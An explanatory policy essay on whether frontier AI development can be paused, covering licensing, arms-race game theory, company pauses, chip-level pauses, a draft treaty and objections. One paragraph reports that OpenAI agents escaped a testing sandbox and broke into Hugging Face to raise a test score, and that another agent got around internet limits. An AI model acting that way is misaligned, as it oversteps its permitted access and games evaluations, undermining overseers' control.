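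The government could therefore control the release of models more easily than the publication of research. It could require a licence to release weights or sell access, much as it licenses aircraft and new drugs. Even if a court decided that models were speech, it could uphold a licensing system that had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a judge, and that required the government to justify each refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two groups the government had designated as terrorist. The Court did not require proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a court might use similar reasoning to restrict an open-weight model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

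A licence for model weights would not have stopped the two students at Brown, who needed only the paper. It could do much more to stop people who cannot currently afford to train a frontier model. Classification would target the remaining group, rival developers with enough money and computers, but it also faces the strongest free-speech objection. It might add little, since companies already keep their best methods secret for business reasons, which the First Amendment allows. Most of the people it would newly silence are university researchers and employees who want to warn the public.

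Enforcing the law would cause problems even if it were valid. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors often avoid trials over leaked secrets because the evidence can reveal more secrets. American classification also does little to restrict researchers in other countries. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for training a reasoning model in January 2025.

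## Can the development of more advanced AI be paused?

A pause on development would stop a company from training a new model, whereas a company that withholds a model still has it. Training a frontier model begins with pretraining, the most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a huge collection of data. The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning and other methods. Most people who call for a pause want companies to stop training models more capable than today's, but would let them keep selling the models they have. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person, and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors.

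### Why people call advanced AI inevitable

Some of the people building advanced AI have said it will arrive whatever they do. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer. Anthropic calls its work a calculated bet. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Developers who act on this replaceability argument can help make it true. Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it took the dangers too lightly, then co-founded Anthropic, which became another competitor at the frontier.

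People who call advanced AI inevitable are usually thinking of profit, rivalry between states or ease of discovery. The profits are large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But AI companies earn their money from models they have already trained. Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports an industry analyst's prediction that a pause on training would not materially slow the companies' growth, because they could keep serving customers.

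President Trump's argument against slowing AI development is based on rivalry between states. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that whoever wins with AI wins. As with the hydrogen bomb in 1949, the outcome therefore depends on what two governments decide, and they could decide differently.

One argument that AI development cannot be paused is that advances are so easy to discover that someone will make them, even if nobody is driven by greed or fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants development stopped, has argued that suitable chips are everywhere and that algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading group could destroy the world with AI, five others could too. For now, though, only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Ease of discovery would probably make a pause harder to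 maintain over time, but it is a poor reason to think that nobody could start one.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the best-known reply to all three. Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethical concerns. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Progress can also be slow without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. Like AI Impacts' later case studies, her examples are limited because an AI company can expect to keep far more of its product's value than a vaccine maker does.

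The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in the Guardian in 2025 that building AI as capable as people is a choice. In Keep the Future Human, an essay in favour of hard global limits, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls its supposed inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". Both are right that people make the decision, but many people make it separately, and each may have a good reason to go ahead if the others do.

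### Is it an arms race?

Grace tests that possibility with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build advanced AI, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds and the AI stays under control, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is some chance that the AI destroys everything and both players lose 10. The table shows one player's average payoffs when that chance is 50%.

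| | Other player waits | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, much like the laboratories in the withholding game of 1939. Both would wait if they trusted each other and build if they didn't.

The answer depends on the chance of disaster, *d*. Building alone is worth −1 − 10*d* + 10(1 − *d*), or 9 − 20*d*, which is positive when *d* is below 45%. Below that level the game is an ordinary arms race, and each player builds regardless of what the other does. If the other player is already building, building is worth −1 − 10*d* and waiting is worth −10, so building is better when *d* is below 90%. Above 90%, neither player has a reason to build.

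Grace made up these payoffs for illustration, and they make losing to a rival as bad as the end of the world. If a disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being attractive when the chance of disaster reaches about 8%, rather than 45%. That is close to the median answer in the surveys Grace cites, where researchers gave a 5% to 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. But the 90% threshold doesn't change, because a rival who builds creates the danger whether or not the other player builds too. Fear of disaster can therefore persuade a player to wait if the rival also waits, but in this game it gives them little reason to wait while the rival builds.

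The players may also disagree about the danger. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismisses predictions of doom as totally unfounded, the Los Angeles Times reports. A player who shares his view will build more advanced AI no matter how worried the other player is.

In Grace's more detailed model, a cautious player can have reason to prioritize safety even if its rival doesn't. In one example, the chance of disaster is only 7% and the rival puts everything into speed, but the rival gets half the benefit of the cautious player's safety research. The cautious player does best by putting everything into safety and letting the rival win, because winning without safety research would be worse than losing to a rival that has half the benefit of it. Grace admits that the models are crude, but they show that going faster isn't automatically the right response to a rival.

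### An objection from inside the industry

On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and to ask only how to make it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

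The same post announced that superintelligence was "arriving", and Wang, who leads the division that Meta set up to build it, was not proposing to stop. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) points out that he did not specify what the industry should change. In September he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued that laboratories should keep advancing while they improved their safeguards (Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*). His post is good evidence that a leading developer thinks the industry has a choice, but not that Meta will slow down.

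Wang also gave a reason to think discovery is becoming easier. He wrote that inventing the atomic bomb was a homework problem compared with the Riemann hypothesis, which is also much more demanding than AI research. If he is right, AI systems could soon do most of the research, and a company would need fewer gifted people to reach the frontier.

### How AI compares with weapons that states gave up

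AI meets few of the conditions that have favoured restraint in weapons programmes. No single institution controls the work, since several American companies and their Chinese rivals are competing. The work is also useful at every stage. Unlike the hydrogen bomb, which earned nobody any money, each new AI model attracts customers and investors who pay for the next one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI with the recombinant DNA work that biologists agreed to limit at Asilomar in 1975, and warns that scientific rivals may hold back but commercial ones rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

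Public opinion is more favourable to restraint. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that public concern about AI and sweeping Democratic victories in the 2026 midterm elections have made American safety laws more likely. Existing models can also partly substitute for better ones, because people are still finding uses for them, but that would not reassure a government that expects its rival to have a much better model.

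Cheating on an AI pause would be easier to detect than secret work on anthrax, because training an advanced model currently takes a very large building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. It would be harder to detect than a hydrogen bomb test, which causes an explosion that other countries can measure from a distance.

### Calls for a pause and actual pauses

People have called for pauses much more often than companies have paused, and no government has ordered a stop.

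| Call or pause | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing | – | Companies trained more powerful models |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nothing | – | Companies continued |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing | – | More employees signed |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Both resumed |
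| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks | Anthropic went on releasing models |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Nothing at first | – | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Most training and testing of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | OpenAI released a new flagship model on 17 November |
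| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Planned to resume in January 2027 |

More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed the 2023 letter, which asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched an AI company, xAI, that July. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

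SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the July 2026 letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all employees of companies building frontier models, including Amodei. According to the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, they asked the American government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They wanted a way to slow down later and did not ask anyone to stop immediately.

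An accident brought about a pause when the letters had not. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the company also deactivated and encrypted an experimental model involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent in a training run got around the company's limits on internet access.

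Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" between these two pauses. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then common standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that included China. Anthropic immediately committed to using the evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Investors took the idea seriously enough that Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's fell 6% on the next trading day.

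Anthropic's delay in November is a better test of voluntary restraint, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Its smaller research projects continued, so it expected to make up part of the lost time. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

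His comparison also suggests that a company can pause for longer than its lead only if it is willing to lose first place or its rivals pause too. If a company is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks, it loses half its lead but stays in front. If the problem takes six months to fix, the company falls three months behind, and its rival trains a similar model anyway.

### A pause built into the chips

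In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years on training frontier models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain it in an interview with the magazine Nautilus. They also wrote *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, with the economist Barry Eichengreen.

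Their idea relies on the difference between training a model and running one, which engineers call inference. During inference, a chip uses the model's fixed weights to turn a question into an answer. During training, it must also work out how to change the weights. Engineers can design a chip that is fast at inference but useless in practice for training a frontier model. In some designs, the circuits themselves contain the weights of one model, so nobody can change them. The pause would work as follows:

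1. The United States and China agree to pause, on condition that each can check what the other is doing.
2. Governments register nearly all the existing chips that could train a frontier model. These chips are expensive, so their owners leave sales and tax records.
3. Factories stop making such chips and produce inference-only ones, which might run only models that had passed safety tests.
4. Until there are enough new chips, inspectors check that nobody is using the old ones for frontier training.
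5. Owners retire the old chips. Internationally governed research centres could keep some for declared scientific work.

The third step is more practical than it sounds because few companies can make advanced chips. Only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. China can make an older type of printing machine but still needs foreign parts for it. Fithian thinks a handful of governments could control the supply of new chips.

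The amount of computing needed to train advanced AI would also help inspectors. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A country that wanted to go further in secret would have to hide an even larger training run while pretending to use the chips for ordinary business.

The proposal would be weaker against research that does not involve training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inference needs relatively few chips, and that a capable enough model could do forbidden research on them. Inference-only chips could stop an AI system from training its successor, but the system might still invent a better training method. Someone with hidden training chips could use that method immediately, and everyone else could use it when the pause ended. Inspectors would therefore need to know what people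 were asking the models to do, as well as which models they were running.

As a simpler first step, governments could require companies to use all their computing power for running trained models for outside customers for a limited time, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests. This would need no new chips, so it could start much sooner, but the companies would still own everything they needed to resume training.

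### A treaty that also restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants no one to build superintelligence until it can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty. People could keep using current AI.

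The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, and allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. To enforce these limits, governments would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Owners would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are commonly used for AI work.

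The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research that makes verification harder might include ways of training one large model on many small, scattered groups of chips. Fithian and Holliday's plan leaves such research mostly unrestricted and is meant to deny people the hardware they would need to use it.

A ban on research would be much harder to check than a limit on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, so they could miss experiments in a secret data centre. They might also miss improvements in training data, because methods for proving which data a model was trained on are not ready for use. In the United States, a ban would face the same free-speech objections as a law that classified AI papers.

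In 2025 the draft treaty's drafters thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that AI progress would make it less effective. Companies have since released much more capable models, so a treaty signed now would start from a worse position.

### Better algorithms and more chips

Any limit on computing becomes less effective as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. If efficiency triples each year, the same result needs a third of the computing after one year and a ninth after two. A model that once required slightly more computing than the treaty allows could then be trained well within the limit.

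The estimate is very uncertain. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The table shows what this means for a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, if training time stays the same.

| Yearly gain | Chips needed after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 31,000 | 5,300 | 280 |
| 3 times | 11,000 | 410 | 2 |
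| 5.3 times | 3,600 | 24 | Fewer than 1 |

At any of these rates, a small company could train models like today's best by the end of a ten-year pause. But the rates come from years when companies were spending enormous sums to improve their algorithms, and a pause would remove much of their reason to do so. Researchers also test new algorithms by training models with them, and a pause would make the largest tests illegal. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that governments could slow algorithmic progress because it depends on scarce human skill.

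If the gain fell to 1.3 times a year, matching today's model would still take about 7,300 chips after ten years, enough for inspectors to have a reasonable chance of finding them. The length of a workable pause therefore depends on this rate. Nobody knows what it would be, because no country has tried such a pause, and people could measure it only after one had started. AI systems that could do research without training new models might keep the rate high.

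A growing supply of chips causes a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. If both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner than it could if they added none, even though it starts just as far behind.

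Suppose a country would need 12 months of secret training to catch up, and inspectors would take 3 months to discover the training. If the country's computing power doubles every year, the time needed to catch up would fall to 6 months after one year and 3 months after two. After that, the country could finish before inspectors noticed. The hardwired pause avoids this problem because factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, but it would not stop algorithms from improving.

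### Objections to a pause

Americans who oppose a pause often argue that China would overtake the United States. Feith (2026) told the Senate's banking committee that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would probably produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI alone. These figures suggest that the United States could pause briefly without being overtaken, but having more chips does not guarantee a long lead in models. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only a few months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so the United States could lose its lead if it stopped alone for a year.

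Grace argues that if only competition with China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so. But it is hard to make an offer that the other side can believe. Amodei wants China to join an eventual agreement while also supporting bills that would make it harder for China to buy American chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan in 1946 for much the same reason.

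Enforcing a pause would also require surveillance. This need not affect ordinary people at first, since nobody can train a frontier model on a home computer. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that inspectors may never find someone training a small model on one machine. But as algorithms improved, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and inspections would become more intrusive. In the table above, if algorithms improve threefold each year, the threshold falls to about 400 chips in five years, few enough to fit in a university's computing centre.

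Some critics suspect the leading companies want a pause to protect themselves from competition. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to shape regulation and use it to prevent competition. A pause would make this easier, because nobody could train a rival to the best existing models. Eichengreen and his colleagues concede that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* objects to letting companies run the body that judges their own models, and adds that an agreement between competitors to restrict output might break American antitrust law. A pause ordered by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem, and Amodei now says only a law could make every company comply.

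Zuckerberg thinks AI companies don't need a slowdown agreement. He argues that customers will avoid AI agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait. These incentives should work well against harm to customers but are weaker against a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

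A pause would also delay any benefits of the new models. Suppose more advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A two-year pause would then result in two million deaths that the AI could have prevented. That is 0.025% of eight billion people, so the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. This favours a pause even if the danger is small, as long as the pause reduces it. But nobody can measure a change of that size, so the calculation can't show whether a particular pause would do any good. Grace also doubts that the benefits and the danger always come together, because people could apply existing techniques to medicine without building superintelligence.

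Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, partly because governments might do it badly. They recommend preparing for it anyway. Their plan is to specify in advance when automated research becomes dangerous, and then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. They also want better ways for countries that distrust each other to verify an agreement.

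Most proposals also don't specify when a pause should end, and deciding in advance would help with this. The 2025 statement required "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be safe, but did not define how much agreement that meant. Anthropic will extend its own delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company itself decides whether it has done enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits that depend on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models, Expansión reports. This aim is sensible, but somebody would have to turn it into a test that a company could fail.

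In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones. A fixed period is clearer than a required level of understanding, and an inspector could check it much more easily. But the period could end before anyone had fixed the problem, and it would delay companies needlessly if the fix was easy.

### What the American and Chinese governments want

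Neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI development by early December 2026. Trump rejected the idea within two days of Amodei's September essay, the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). China has not limited the training of frontier models either. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced talks on AI, where they could discuss a pause if they ever want one.

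In his November essay, Amodei called for evaluators and a waiting period, and also for Congress to let the government halt the development of any model that has become too powerful to contain easily. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The heads of the two leading AI companies were therefore asking for more restraint than the American government was willing to impose.

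The government relies instead on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed in September. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which compares forty laws and other instruments on AI, finds nothing in the accord that gives anyone the power to halt a system.
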